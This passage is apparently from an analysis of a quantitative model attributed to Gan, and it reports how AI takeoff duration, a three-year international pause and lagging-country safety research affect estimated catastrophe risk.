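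Doubling the full-speed takeoff to 36 months moves the first of these dates only slightly, to month 19.1. A five-year takeoff probably wouldn't move it much either, because the date depends mainly on how fast compute grows and how far apart the countries are. But a pause removes less of the risk when development takes longer afterwards. After a three-year joint pause, the chance of catastrophe is 2.3% with an 18-month takeoff and 10.3% with a 36-month one. Most of the remaining risk with the 36-month takeoff comes from the country that is behind, whose safety research Gan assumes to be half as productive. If that country's safety research matched the leader's, the chance would fall to 1.5%, so a slower takeoff makes it more important for an agreement to cover safety research as well as the pause.
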